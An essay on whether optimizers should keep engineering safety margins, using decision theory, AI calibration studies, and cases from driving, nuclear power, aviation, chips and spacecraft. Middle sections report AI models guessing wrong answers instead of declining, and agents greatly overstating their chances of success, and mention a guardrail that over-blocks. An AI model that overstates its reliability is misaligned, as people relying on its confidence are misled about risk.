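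*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. That may be a fair summary of what the physics implies, but nobody's arguments are reliable enough to justify an overall probability that low.

If a model puts a risk at one in a million, correcting a flaw in the model can lower that estimate by at most one in a million, but can raise it by far more. This is true even if, as critics could object, a flaw is as likely to make the model overstate the risk as understate it.

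A second argument can also reduce the danger if it does not share the flaws of the first. In the beam example, suppose another method also gives a failure chance of one in a million and has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong. If the two methods' errors are independent, the total risk drops from 11 in a million to about 1. If a tenth of the flaws in the first method also affect the second, the total is about 2, and if they share every flaw, it stays at 11. An optimizer that has a copy of itself check the design may gain little, because the copy is likely to make many of the same mistakes. Ord and colleagues recommend giving a separate team the job of showing that the danger is real.

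### Lifeboats for an unsinkable ship

The Titanic's hull had sixteen watertight compartments, and the ship could stay afloat with four of them flooded. People therefore believed it could not sink, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson imagines that a shipbuilder produces a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. That money would save far more people elsewhere, so a cost-benefit analysis rejects the lifeboats. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the calculations may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

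The possibility of error does not settle the matter by itself, because it also matters how likely the error is. Suppose the lifeboats cost $3 million and would save 3,000 people if the ship sank:

| Chance that the model is badly wrong | Chance of sinking if it is | Total chance of sinking | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 in a million | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 11 in a million | $91 million |
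| 1 in 100 | 1% | 101 in a million | $9.9 million |

An owner willing to spend up to $10 million to save a life would fit the lifeboats only in the last case. So an expected-utility maximizer could agree with Hansson about the lifeboats, but it would need two numbers that the hull calculation doesn't provide.

Hansson doubts that any calculation can supply safety margins, because it would have to correct accurately for the possibility that it is itself wrong. Ord and colleagues partly agree. They accept that an argument can allow for errors in its parts, but say it can't fully allow for its own failure, because that takes a further argument, which may also be flawed.

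Despite this regress, a crude allowance for error is usually closer to the truth than none, even though nobody can make it exact. Ord and colleagues apply their method to their own paper and suppose, very pessimistically, a 90 per cent chance that they are mistaken and that people should take reports at face value. The remaining 10 per cent chance that they are right would still raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

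Lifeboats have another advantage that the table leaves out, which is that they work whether an iceberg, a fire or a bad weld sinks the ship, so the owner does not have to predict the cause. Thicker hull plates help only against some causes, and the designer chooses their thickness with the same theory that may be wrong. Swedish plans for nuclear waste use the same principle as lifeboats. The waste is sealed in a copper canister, which is surrounded by clay and buried deep in rock. Hansson notes that the usual risk analysis would not require all these barriers, but if the copper fails for a reason the calculations left out, the clay may still hold the waste.

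### Giving the unknown a probability

Bayesians can reply to Hansson by including the doubt in the calculation. The program weights several models by how plausible they are and averages their predictions. In the example of distribution arbitrariness, the chance that the load on the beam exceeds 200 kN was about 1 in 29,000 on the gamma curve and 1 in 6,300 on the lognormal. With equal weights, the average is about 1 in 10,300, so the beam just passes a limit of 1 in 10,000.

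The program can add a catch-all hypothesis for causes of failure that nobody has thought of. Suppose this hypothesis has a weight of 1 per cent. If the beam's chance of failing under it is also 1 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 5,100 and the program rejects the beam. If the chance under the catch-all is only 1 in 10,000, the overall figure hardly changes and the beam passes. The engineers can improve the two curves by measuring loads, but the decision here depends on the catch-all's weight and failure chance, which are both guesses.

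Experience can improve the guesses somewhat. If none of 100 similar beams fails during its working life, Bayes' rule lowers the weight of the more alarming catch-all from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. But this assumes that the unknown cause could have acted on those beams. If it acts only in a kind of storm that has not yet occurred, their survival is hardly evidence against it.

The program also needs an estimate of how much harm an unimagined failure would do. A beam that sags slowly is less dangerous than one that snaps, because people have time to leave. An expected-utility calculation needs a value for each outcome, and an outcome that nobody has described is hard to value.

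Mathematical guarantees for Bayesian methods have a similar gap. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how an AI system could bound the chance that an action does harm when it does not know which theory of the world is true. With enough independent observations from an unchanging source, the probability the system gives the true theory approaches 100 per cent, provided it started above zero. If the true theory is not among those the system considers, the probability shifts to whichever of them fit the data best. More data can then make the system very confident in a theory that is wrong about the danger.

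None of this shows that refusing to give a number is better. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, argues that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable when people have to choose and doing nothing is one of the options. The engineers who warned against launching Challenger had no large statistical trials to rely on either. A designer who won't estimate the chance of an unknown failure still has to choose a beam's thickness, and a thin beam makes sense only if that chance is low.

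### A method of choosing or a standard of choice

Clausen and Cantwell describe a way to accept both expected utility and safety factors. They distinguish a decision method, a procedure for choosing, from a criterion of rightness, the standard that makes a choice right. Someone can believe that the right action is the one with the highest expected utility and still act without calculating it. For example, many drivers follow a rule to stay three seconds behind the car in front. The rule reflects reaction times, brake quality and the value of arriving sooner, but a driver who tried to calculate all this while driving would endanger others. Clausen and Cantwell regard safety factors as decision methods of this kind.

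If they are right, departing from a factor of 2 is not wrong in itself, and an optimizer should use a better method if it has one. But the optimizer's own calculation is also a method and should be judged by the same standard. A program that estimates the probabilities of rare failures poorly may calculate every beam's expected utility and still produce worse beams than a program that follows a fixed factor.

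Long use can count in favour of a rule even when nobody remembers the reasons for it. Clausen and Cantwell compare this to a blindfolded walker who looks for a hilltop by feeling the slope at each step, then forgets the step. The walker may end up in a good place without being able to explain why it is good. Clausen and Cantwell do not know how good the statistics must be before engineers should replace such a rule with them.

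However, safety factors are not always the cautious choice. In an invented example, Clausen and Cantwell suppose that the highest dose of a chemical that does not blind rats is 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Applying a safety factor of 10 gives a supposedly safe human dose of 0.4 milligrams per kilogram. A statistical analysis of the same tests, combined with data on how much more sensitive people are than rats, puts the highest harmless dose for people between about 0.15 and 33 milligrams per kilogram, with at least 90 per cent confidence. The 0.4 dose is nearly three times the lower end of that range, so an optimizer that relied on this analysis might choose a larger margin than the traditional one.

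### Choosing with a range of probabilities

A program can also use a range of probabilities when it does not have a single one. There are several rules for choosing an action based on a range, and they can lead to different choices.

Suppose that a ship's designers have two theories about its main danger. If it is a leak, lifeboats will save many people. If it is capsizing, lifeboats high on the deck make the ship more top-heavy and do more harm than good. The expected cost of each design over the ship's life, in millions of dollars and including deaths, is:

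| Lifeboats | If leaks are the main danger | If capsizing is the main danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 |
| Places for half the people | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Places for everyone | 2 | 9 |

The evidence is consistent with any probability from 20 to 80 per cent that leaks are the main danger, and the best single estimate is 40 per cent. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer uses that estimate and fits no lifeboats, at an expected cost of $5.2 million.

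Maximin expected utility ranks each option by its worst expected result across the range. The expected cost could be as high as $8.4 million without lifeboats and $7.6 million with a full set. With half the places, it is $6.5 million throughout the range, so the rule selects that option.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule that first keeps only the options that would be best under at least one probability in the range, and then chooses the one whose worst expected result is least bad. The first step rules out half the places, because one of the other two options always has an expected cost below $5.8 million. The second step chooses the full set over none, because its worst case is better. Levi's theory also allows for a range of values, which could help when people disagree about how much to spend to save a life.

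Robust satisficing, Ben-Haim's method, chooses the option that meets a requirement under the largest possible error, so its choice depends on the requirement. If the expected cost must not exceed $7 million, it chooses half the lifeboat places, which meets the limit at every probability of leaks. If the limit is $6 million, it chooses no lifeboats, which meets the limit at the best guess and continues to meet it until the probability of leaks passes 50 per cent. Half the places never meets that limit, and a full set does not meet it at the best guess.

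So each of the three designs wins under some rule, given the same facts. Better information can reduce the disagreement. If evidence narrowed the range to between 30 and 45 per cent, maximin and Levi's rule would both select the design without lifeboats, as the expected-utility maximizer does. A more capable optimizer might narrow the range this way, but it would have to be right about where the range ends.

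Critics of rules based on the worst case consider them too cautious. Maximin judges an option only by its worst case, even if the option does much better in every other case, and considering one more alarming theory can change the choice. Bengio and colleagues encountered this problem in a simulation. On each of up to 25 turns, a program chose among ten actions with unknown rewards, but an unexpectedly high reward set off an explosion that ended the game. A guardrail blocked any action that was too dangerous according to at least one theory that was still plausible.

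The results depended heavily on the threshold, the weight a theory needed to count as plausible. With a very low threshold, the guardrail blocked nearly everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With a high threshold, it seldom blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At thresholds in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories. The program started with 1,024 equally weighted theories, so the threshold must be about 1 in 20,000 to give 95 per cent confidence that the true theory always stays on the list. That is close to the level at which the guardrail blocks almost every action. Bengio and colleagues list over-caution among the open problems.

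The same worry applies to expected utility if small probabilities of enormous harm can outweigh everything else, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Ord and colleagues discuss whether their argument would forbid someone to drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. The case for spare strength in a beam survives this reply, because extra steel protects against many kinds of overloads and flaws, and far fewer mechanisms would make a stronger beam more dangerous.

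### Do capable AI systems know when they may be wrong?

These methods work better if the optimizer has a good idea of how often it is wrong. Current AI systems differ greatly in this respect, even highly capable ones. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, asks them difficult factual questions and lets them say they don't know. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that are not correct, which include wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer.

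Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates for October, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) adds two models from November:

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
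| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

The 59 per cent rate is a share of the questions not answered correctly, rather than of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11 per cent of the rest, or about 5 per cent of the total. The scores for Claude Opus 5.5 imply that it got about 65 per cent right and 17 per cent wrong, so it gave more correct answers than Carbon but also nearly four times as many wrong ones.

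Guessing does not fall steadily as models improve. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate fell from 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The later GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's overall intelligence index but guessed more often. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that the older models Grok 4 and GPT-5 were both 39 per cent accurate but had hallucination rates of 64 and 81 per cent respectively.

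A test of recall is weak evidence about design or planning. Artificial Analysis (2025) notes that in some tasks, such as writing code, an attempt that may not work can still be useful, because people can test the result. A factual question also has a known answer and a clear way to decline. A program designing a bridge might report that it does not have the weight of a particular lorry, yet fail to detect that its model leaves out flutter.

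Researchers have therefore also asked AI agents to predict whether they will succeed at whole tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded 22 per cent of the time predicted a success rate of 77 per cent. The agents tended to be better at telling successes from failures before starting a task than when reviewing the finished work, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Their estimates were best calibrated when they were asked to look for bugs, which fits the advice to have someone argue that the danger is real.

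Agents can also become worse at judging their own chances of success as they work. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested this on software tasks with many steps. Most OpenAI models became slightly better at predicting success as they worked, while Claude models became worse and more overconfident. These were older models, so the difference between the two companies' models may no longer hold.

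Overconfidence persists in harder work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50 per cent chance of settling. It greatly overestimated its chances, though it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it solved. Some of the overestimate may be an optimizer's curse, since the model chose problems for which its forecast was high. Even if such probabilities are too high to set the size of a safety margin, their ranking could still help a designer decide which calculations to check first.

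Some results are more encouraging. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Two models did better than the human tester, and larger models and longer reasoning generally improved calibration. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better. Training can also help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for predicting the outcome of its task, and turns a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal of success or failure. The method needs tasks that end in clear success or failure, and it needs more failures to learn from than a bridge designer will have.

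People can correct for a system's overconfidence or underconfidence if they have records of how often it was right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) finds that, when answering questions from documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 per cent confidence but was right about 82 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. A user who knows these results can treat 98 per cent confidence from GPT-5.6 Sol as about 82 per cent on similar questions.

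Nobody can correct a claimed one-in-a-million failure chance this way, because checking it would take millions of trials. At best, a designer can use the system's record on common tasks as a rough guide to how often its arguments are wrong. If a safety argument were as likely to be wrong as those answers, at 18 per cent, and a wrong argument still meant a 1 per cent chance of failure, the total risk to the beam would be about 1,800 in a million instead of 11. Independent reviewers would have to catch more than 99 per cent of the flawed arguments to bring the risk back to 11 in a million.

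## When has it been right to run with less margin?

Engineers have often reduced a margin once they could measure or control what it protected against, and some of these reductions have lasted for decades. Examples include cars, nuclear reactors, airliners, computer chips and spacecraft. In each case, better information or control replaced only part of the margin, and something else had to cover the mistakes nobody foresaw.

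### Following more closely

Drivers leave a gap to the car in front partly because people react slowly. A computer reacts faster, so it can follow more closely. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calculate the smallest gap at which a car can always avoid hitting the one in front:

gap = v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

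The rear car travels at speed v and the front car at speed u. The rear car's reaction time is ρ, and its maximum acceleration during that time is a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance.

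Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), with a at 2, b at 6 and B at 8 metres per second squared:

| Reaction time (seconds) | Distance before braking (metres) | Rear car's braking distance | Front car's braking distance | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 47.3 | 90.8 | 56.3 | 81.8 |
| 0.2 | 6.0 | 77.0 | 56.3 | 26.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 75.0 | 56.3 | 18.8 |

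Cutting the rear car's reaction time from 1.5 to 0.2 seconds shortens the gap it needs behind the front car by two-thirds. It would still need about 19 metres even if it reacted instantly, because the front car may brake harder than it can, and only better brakes would reduce that distance.

The rear car cannot determine B, because it depends on the front car's brakes. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the 82-metre and 27-metre gaps are both about 11 metres too short, and a rear car that takes the full reaction time its gap allows for hits the front car at about 42 kilometres per hour. A driver who keeps 82 metres but reacts in 1 second needs only 71 metres against the harder braking, and stops in time. A computer that keeps 27 metres still hits the front car, because it always takes the 0.2 seconds its gap allows for.

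The computer could instead use its faster reaction for extra safety by keeping the 82-metre gap. If the front car stopped dead, the computer's car would need 83 metres to stop, just one more than it had. But with cars 5 metres long, a lane carries about 3,400 cars an hour at the shorter gap, compared with 1,200 at the longer one.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, acknowledge that their formula for following distance is safer if it assumes the front car can brake very hard, but that cars would then leave gaps too large for traffic to flow normally. They want regulators to help set values such as this braking limit, because the values determine what each driver may assume about everyone else. They prove that a car following their rules will never hit another from behind, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed.

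They prefer this proof to a record of safe driving because a record takes so long to build. Showing that an automated car causes at most one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. The proof covers the car's decisions but not its perception, so they also want at least two independent sensing systems to be able to detect any object.

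The formula also needs correct measurements of the road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that ice and slopes greatly change the safe distance. If the front car brakes on dry road and the rear car is on ice, where it can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, the gap must be about 181 metres, even with a 0.2-second reaction time. Few people would want to use a car that kept the worst-case distance everywhere. The paper therefore proposes dividing driving conditions into narrow sets and proving a distance safe for each, so the car must recognize which set it is in.

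A margin that depends on fast reactions can also disappear suddenly. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the formula to driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle. At 30 metres per second, every tenth of a second of network delay adds about 4 metres to the safe gap. If the connection failed and a human driver had to take over 27 metres behind the car in front, the driver would have to go 2 metres per second slower than that car for about 27 seconds to restore the 82-metre gap.

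Public crash totals do not show how companies have chosen to use their cars' faster reactions. Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes, for example, covers many kinds of crashes, so it does not show how closely the cars follow other vehicles or how much room they leave for cyclists and pedestrians.

### More power from the same reactor

An American nuclear reactor's licence limits how much heat the reactor may produce. Operators cannot measure that heat directly, so they calculate it, largely from the flow of feedwater, the water the plant turns into steam. When operators analysed an accident in which the reactor loses its cooling water, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required them to assume that the reactor had been running at 102 per cent of its licensed power, to allow for measurement errors.

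Here the purpose of the margin was clear. NRC (1999) staff argued that the rule was unnecessarily strict for operators who could prove that their measurements were more accurate. Since June 2000 operators have been able to assume a smaller error. In an example from NRC (2007), an operator installs a flow meter that reduces the error in measured power to 0.5 per cent, and may then raise the licensed power by 1.5 per cent. The power assumed in the accident analysis stays the same:

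100 × 1.02 = 102

101.5 × 1.005 ≈ 102

The NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* lists 73 power increases of this type, each between 0.4 and 1.7 per cent. Together they add about 3,450 megawatts of heat, nearly as much as one large reactor produces.

The new meters measured flow by sending ultrasound through the water. Older meters, called venturis, measure it at a narrowing in the pipe. Deposits can foul a venturi and distort its reading, so the operator unknowingly runs the reactor below its limit. In 1999 Exelon began using Crossflow ultrasonic meters to correct the venturi readings at its Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois and recover the lost power. According to NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004), Exelon did not use the meters to raise the licensed limit, and the regulator had not specifically reviewed their use to correct venturi readings.

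The four reactors at the two plants were identical, but with the new meters Byron produced more power than Braidwood. After repeated evaluations, Exelon concluded that the meters were wrong and that all four reactors had exceeded their licensed power. *INPO Classifies Overpower Condition as Significant* (Crane, 2004), a memo to Exelon's staff, put the highest level at 102.6 per cent, at Byron's first reactor. Engineers at Byron found that the flow measured in the main pipe did not match the flow measured in the four pipes that branch from it (NRC, 2003). By then the meters had been in use for about four years.

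The reading that showed the most room for extra power was also the least accurate, as the optimizer's curse would suggest. An operator who wants more power has little reason to question such a reading. At Byron, the comparison with a twin plant still led to doubts about the meter.

The NRC found that running a few per cent above the limit would have made the accidents it considered only slightly worse. The accident analyses used cautious assumptions and their results were well within the safety limits, so there was room for an error that the 2 per cent allowance did not fully cover. Byron and Braidwood had kept that allowance. At a plant that had given up 1.5 points of it to run at higher power, the same error would have raised actual power to about 104.1 per cent of the original limit, 2.1 points above the level used in the accident analysis.

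Official approval had not prevented the problem. In 2000 NRC staff had accepted that the Crossflow meter could reduce the error to 0.5 per cent or less, depending on how the plant installed it. NRC's *SRXB Hot Topics* (2007), a staff note, acknowledges that the 2000 safety evaluations did not adequately address how water flows through the pipes, and reports that six plants had exceeded their power limits. In September 2007 the regulator suspended its approval for new uses. Among other things, it objected that the manufacturer assumed a laboratory calibration would hold in a plant and did not require regular checks there against a national standard.

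The NRC kept the principle, and it re-examined a competing ultrasonic meter and found it acceptable. The operator of Fort Calhoun in Nebraska learned of possible errors in the Crossflow meter before using its approved power increase. It asked to return to the old limit, and the NRC allowed this within a week. In 2014, the NRC approved increases of 1.6 per cent at Byron and Braidwood after reviewing how the plants would monitor their power and respond to reports of faulty equipment. More recently, it has considered a proposal to justify such increases with a mathematical method that reconciles data from different instruments. The method could reveal a meter that disagrees with the others, but an error shared by many instruments would be harder to find.

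### Aircraft 1,000 feet apart

The vertical distance between aircraft protects against many kinds of error, whereas the NRC's 2 per cent allowance covered only one. Pressure altimeters become less accurate at greater heights, and in 1960 the required separation above about 29,000 feet rose from 1,000 to 2,000 feet. According to the *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012), published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, that starting height depended more on how high aircraft then flew than on measurements.

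Fuel shortages in the 1970s made the extra vertical separation expensive. Aircraft burn less fuel near their best height, and controllers can offer more heights when the separation is 1,000 feet instead of 2,000. Several countries began studying the risk in 1982, and in 1988 an ICAO panel concluded that 1,000 feet was technically feasible. The North Atlantic region was the first to adopt it, in March 1997.

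The panel's safety target was at most 2.5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. It covered only errors in how accurately aircraft keep their height, not turbulence, emergencies, or mistakes by pilots and controllers. The North Atlantic planners therefore added a limit of 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from loss of vertical separation due to any cause.

Aircraft had to meet new accuracy standards, and authorities had to keep measuring their heights from outside the aircraft, because a faulty altimeter can mislead both pilots and controllers. ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting of the Regional Airspace Safety Monitoring Advisory* (2026) reports that monitors for North America and the Pacific found large altimeter errors in 278 aircraft between 2016 and 2026.

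The same report gives estimates for 2025, in fatal accidents per billion flight hours:

| Airspace | Height-keeping errors | Mistakes and other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and nearby islands | 0.10 | 2.10 | 2.2 |
| Indonesia | 0.15 | 2.03 | 2.17 |
| China | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The risk that the 1988 panel studied is now by far the smaller part of the total. In the Australian region, perfect altimeters would reduce the total risk by only about 5 per cent. Most of the risk comes from aircraft flying at the wrong height, often because one control centre passed incorrect information to the next. *Elevated Risk of Mid Air Collision at Airspace Boundaries in RVSM Airspace* (CAAM, July 2025), a notice from Malaysia's aviation regulator, warned airlines and controllers about this danger.

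Between the American mainland and Hawaii, the estimated total was 15.1 in 2024 and 6.4 in 2025, both above the limit of 5. Errors in handing aircraft over accounted for 37 of the 42 height deviations reported in 2025. The 1,000-foot rule stayed in force while controllers worked on the cause. For example, they now have a tool that can warn them of conflicts caused by incorrect information, though they must start each check manually.

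These estimates also depend on people reporting their mistakes. MIDRMA's *RVSM Safety Monitoring Report (SMR) 2025* (2026) puts the risk in the Middle East well below the limits, but notes that several countries report deviations inadequately. The estimated risk in North Korea's airspace for 2025 was zero, but that was based on no reported deviations in 319 flight hours, which is far too few to test a limit of 5 accidents per billion hours.

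### When accurate navigation makes collisions likelier

Better navigation had meanwhile removed an unplanned protection. Aircraft used to stray to either side of their route, so two that were at the same height by mistake would usually still miss each other. With satellite navigation, both may fly within a few tens of metres of the centre line.

Suppose two aircraft with 35-metre wingspans pass on the same route at the same height. If their distances from the centre line have a standard deviation of one nautical mile (1,852 metres), their wings overlap sideways in about 1 per cent of passes. With a standard deviation of 30 metres, they overlap in about 59 per cent. *Strategic Lateral Offset Procedure (SLOP)* (2010), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, cites the 2006 collision over Brazil between a business jet and a Boeing 737, both flying within metres of the centre line.

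SKYbrary's *Strategic Lateral Offset* explains that accurate navigation raises the risk of collision when pilots depart from their clearance, when controllers issue a wrong clearance, or when aircraft on the same route lose their vertical separation. It adds no such risk when every aircraft is at the right height, so a program that assumed correct heights would have no reason to move aircraft off the centre line.

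Since 2004 crews in some remote airspace have been able to restore the sideways spacing deliberately. They fly on the centre line, or one or two nautical miles to its right, and should choose at random. If the shares of aircraft on the three lines are p₀, p₁ and p₂, the chance that two aircraft flying in the same direction are on the same line is:

p₀² + p₁² + p₂²

Aircraft flying in opposite directions move to opposite sides, so they share a line only if both stay in the centre, with a chance of p₀²:

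| Share on centre line, 1 mile and 2 miles | Same line, same direction | Same line, opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 67%, 16.5%, 16.5% | 50% | 45% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 46% | 36% |
| One-third each | 33% | 11% |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 100% | 0% |

The second row agrees with a figure IFALPA quotes, that the risk halves if a third of aircraft use an offset. The third row is the pattern over the North Atlantic at the end of 2009. One airline used an offset on 96 per cent of its flights but nearly always chose one mile, so its aircraft gained little protection from one another when flying in the same direction. An optimizer that gave every aircraft the same "best" offset would create the same problem.

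Researchers are now studying whether to halve the vertical separation again. In *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry*, Boshuizen, Klein Obbink and colleagues (2025) find that aircraft 500 feet apart could in theory narrowly meet the technical target if they measured height by satellite instead of air pressure. But interference can block or falsify satellite signals, and collision-warning equipment also presents problems. If satellites supplied both an aircraft's height and its position, one fault could affect both.

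Wakes, the turbulence that aircraft leave behind them, are another uncertainty. Flight Safety Digest's *Global Implementation of RVSM Nears Completion* (2004) found that wakes had not become a significant problem with 1,000 feet of vertical separation. But Bauer and Koloschin (2025) note that limited reporting makes it hard to tell how frequent and severe wake encounters are at cruising height. The good experience at 1,000 feet is therefore weak evidence about 500 feet.

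### Chips that correct their own errors

A failed calculation inside a processor does far less harm than a collision, if the chip detects it in time. Signals have to reach the end of each circuit before the next clock tick, and they travel more slowly at low voltage. Designers therefore add enough voltage for the slowest chip at an unfavourable temperature, although most chips seldom need it. The extra voltage adds substantially to energy use because the energy for each operation rises roughly with the square of the voltage.

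*Razor*, by Ernst, Kim and colleagues, describes an earlier way to trim this reserve. The chip uses the delay through a chain of simple circuits to predict the delay in its slowest important circuit, and adjusts its voltage accordingly. But the chain cannot detect a drop in voltage elsewhere on the chip, so designers still have to add a margin.

Razor checks the working circuits themselves. It records a signal at the clock tick and again slightly later. If the two values differ, the signal arrived late, and the chip restores the correct value and continues. Razor lowers the voltage until these errors begin to appear, then adjusts it to keep them rare. Blaauw (2004) reports energy savings of up to 64.2 per cent for two simulated circuits, while the Razor circuitry added at most 3.1 per cent to energy use in normal operation. Manufactured chips with related circuits have saved more than 30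 per cent.

Running the chip at the voltage where errors begin is sensible because correcting each error takes a small, known amount of energy. A 20 per cent cut in voltage reduces the energy per operation to 64 per cent of what the chip used with its full margin. If one operation in 1,000 then fails, and correcting it takes as much energy as ten operations, the total rises only to 64.6 per cent. If one in ten failed, the total would be 128 per cent. *A Self Tuning DVS Processor*, which reports tests on 33 chips, describes a timing error as a trade-off between energy savings and recovery overhead, not as a catastrophic failure.

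Even so, the chip keeps some margin. The later reading can correct the earlier one only if the later reading is right, so the voltage must be high enough for every signal to arrive by the time it is taken. The chip must also correct an error before sending the result out. If a wrong value had already made a motor move, correcting the value would not undo the movement.

Optimizing the rest of the chip can make this reserve harder to use. Designers save power by slowing circuits that have time to spare, until many of them finish just before the tick, much as many parts of the optimized roof truss reach their limits together. *Architectural Techniques for Adaptive Computing* (2008) calls the result a "timing wall". If ten independent circuits each have a one in a million chance of being late on a given tick, at least one is late about once every 100,000 ticks. With 1,000 such circuits, at least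 one is late about once every 1,000 ticks.

Manufacturers can use the recovered margin to make each chip more efficient or to increase the share of a batch that meets the specification, according to *A Power-Efficient 32 bit ARM Processor Using Timing-Error Detection and Correction* (Bull, Das and colleagues, 2011). The second use lets them sell slower chips that they would otherwise have to reject.

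### A lighter spacecraft

A spacecraft cannot restore a broken wing, yet NASA uses a safety factor of 1.4 where airliners need 1.5. Zipay and colleagues estimate the saving from studies of aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950:

(1.4 ÷ 1.5)^0.604 ≈ 0.96

The structure therefore weighs about 4 per cent less. In the 1990s NASA engineers from both crewed and robotic programmes agreed on a minimum factor of 1.4 for metal structures. They saw no reason to use a lower factor on robotic craft, because the weight saved would not have justified the added risk.

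The factor of 1.4 came from a study for the booster of the X-20, a planned US Air Force spaceplane. The engineers intended it for that booster only, and paired it with a second factor of 1.1 against permanent bending. NASA's programmes later accepted 1.4 without that second condition, using a factor of just 1.0 against permanent bending.

NASA added other safeguards. It updated the ascent software on the day of launch to limit the loads, restricted how spacecraft flew during re-entry, and used instruments to compare its structural models with real flights. Zipay and colleagues offer a simple model that shows how much such controls must achieve. It assumes that loads follow a normal distribution, that the structure has exactly its required strength, and that the design limit lies a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean. If that number is three, lowering the safety factor from 1.5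 to 1.4 moves the breaking point from 4.5 standard deviations to 4.2 and raises the chance of breaking from about 1 in 294,000 to 1 in 75,000. In this model, controls that reduced the spread of the loads by about 7 per cent would make up the difference.

The real loads sometimes exceeded what was planned for. On the first Space Shuttle flight, the pressure wave from the boosters' ignition came at a higher frequency than expected and matched one of the orbiter's natural bending frequencies. Inspectors later found a buckled strut. NASA replaced it and used water to weaken the pressure wave on later flights. On the third flight, the wind changed between the last balloon measurement and the launch, and one spot on the wing carried slightly more than its design limit.

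Apollo 15 lost one of its parachutes and landed at 10 metres per second instead of 8.5, so the structure had to absorb about 38 per cent more energy. Better wind forecasts would not have helped, and the crew depended on the structure's remaining strength.

### What the successful reductions had in common

These cases suggest some conditions for cutting a margin. First, people should know which part of the margin the new information replaces. This was easiest at the nuclear plants, where the rule specified the error that the margin covered. In the following-distance formula, a faster reaction reduces the terms that contain ρ but not the difference in braking. The aircraft case was less clear, because the old separation had also given some protection against controllers' mistakes, which better altimeters did nothing to prevent.

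Operators also need a warning early enough to act on. In Razor, the warning comes within a fraction of a clock cycle. At Byron it took years, which was tolerable only because the excess power did little harm. The time needed to restore the margin matters too. A reactor can reduce its power quickly, but a car that can no longer react quickly needs many seconds to open a safe gap.

The warning has to come from something that does not share the original error. The cases differ in what supplied that check, and in what protection was left if it failed:

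| Margin | Independent check | Protection that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between cars | A second sensing system | The allowance for unequal brakes |
| Reactor power | Other flow meters and a twin plant | Cautious accident analysis |
| Height between aircraft | Measurements from outside the aircraft | Sideways offsets and collision warnings |
| Chip voltage | A second, later reading | The time before that reading |
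| Spacecraft strength | Instruments and inspections in real flights | A factor of 1.4 |

A more capable optimizer can measure more and react faster, but it cannot independently check its own measurements. At Byron, taking more readings from the same meter would have repeated the meter's error.

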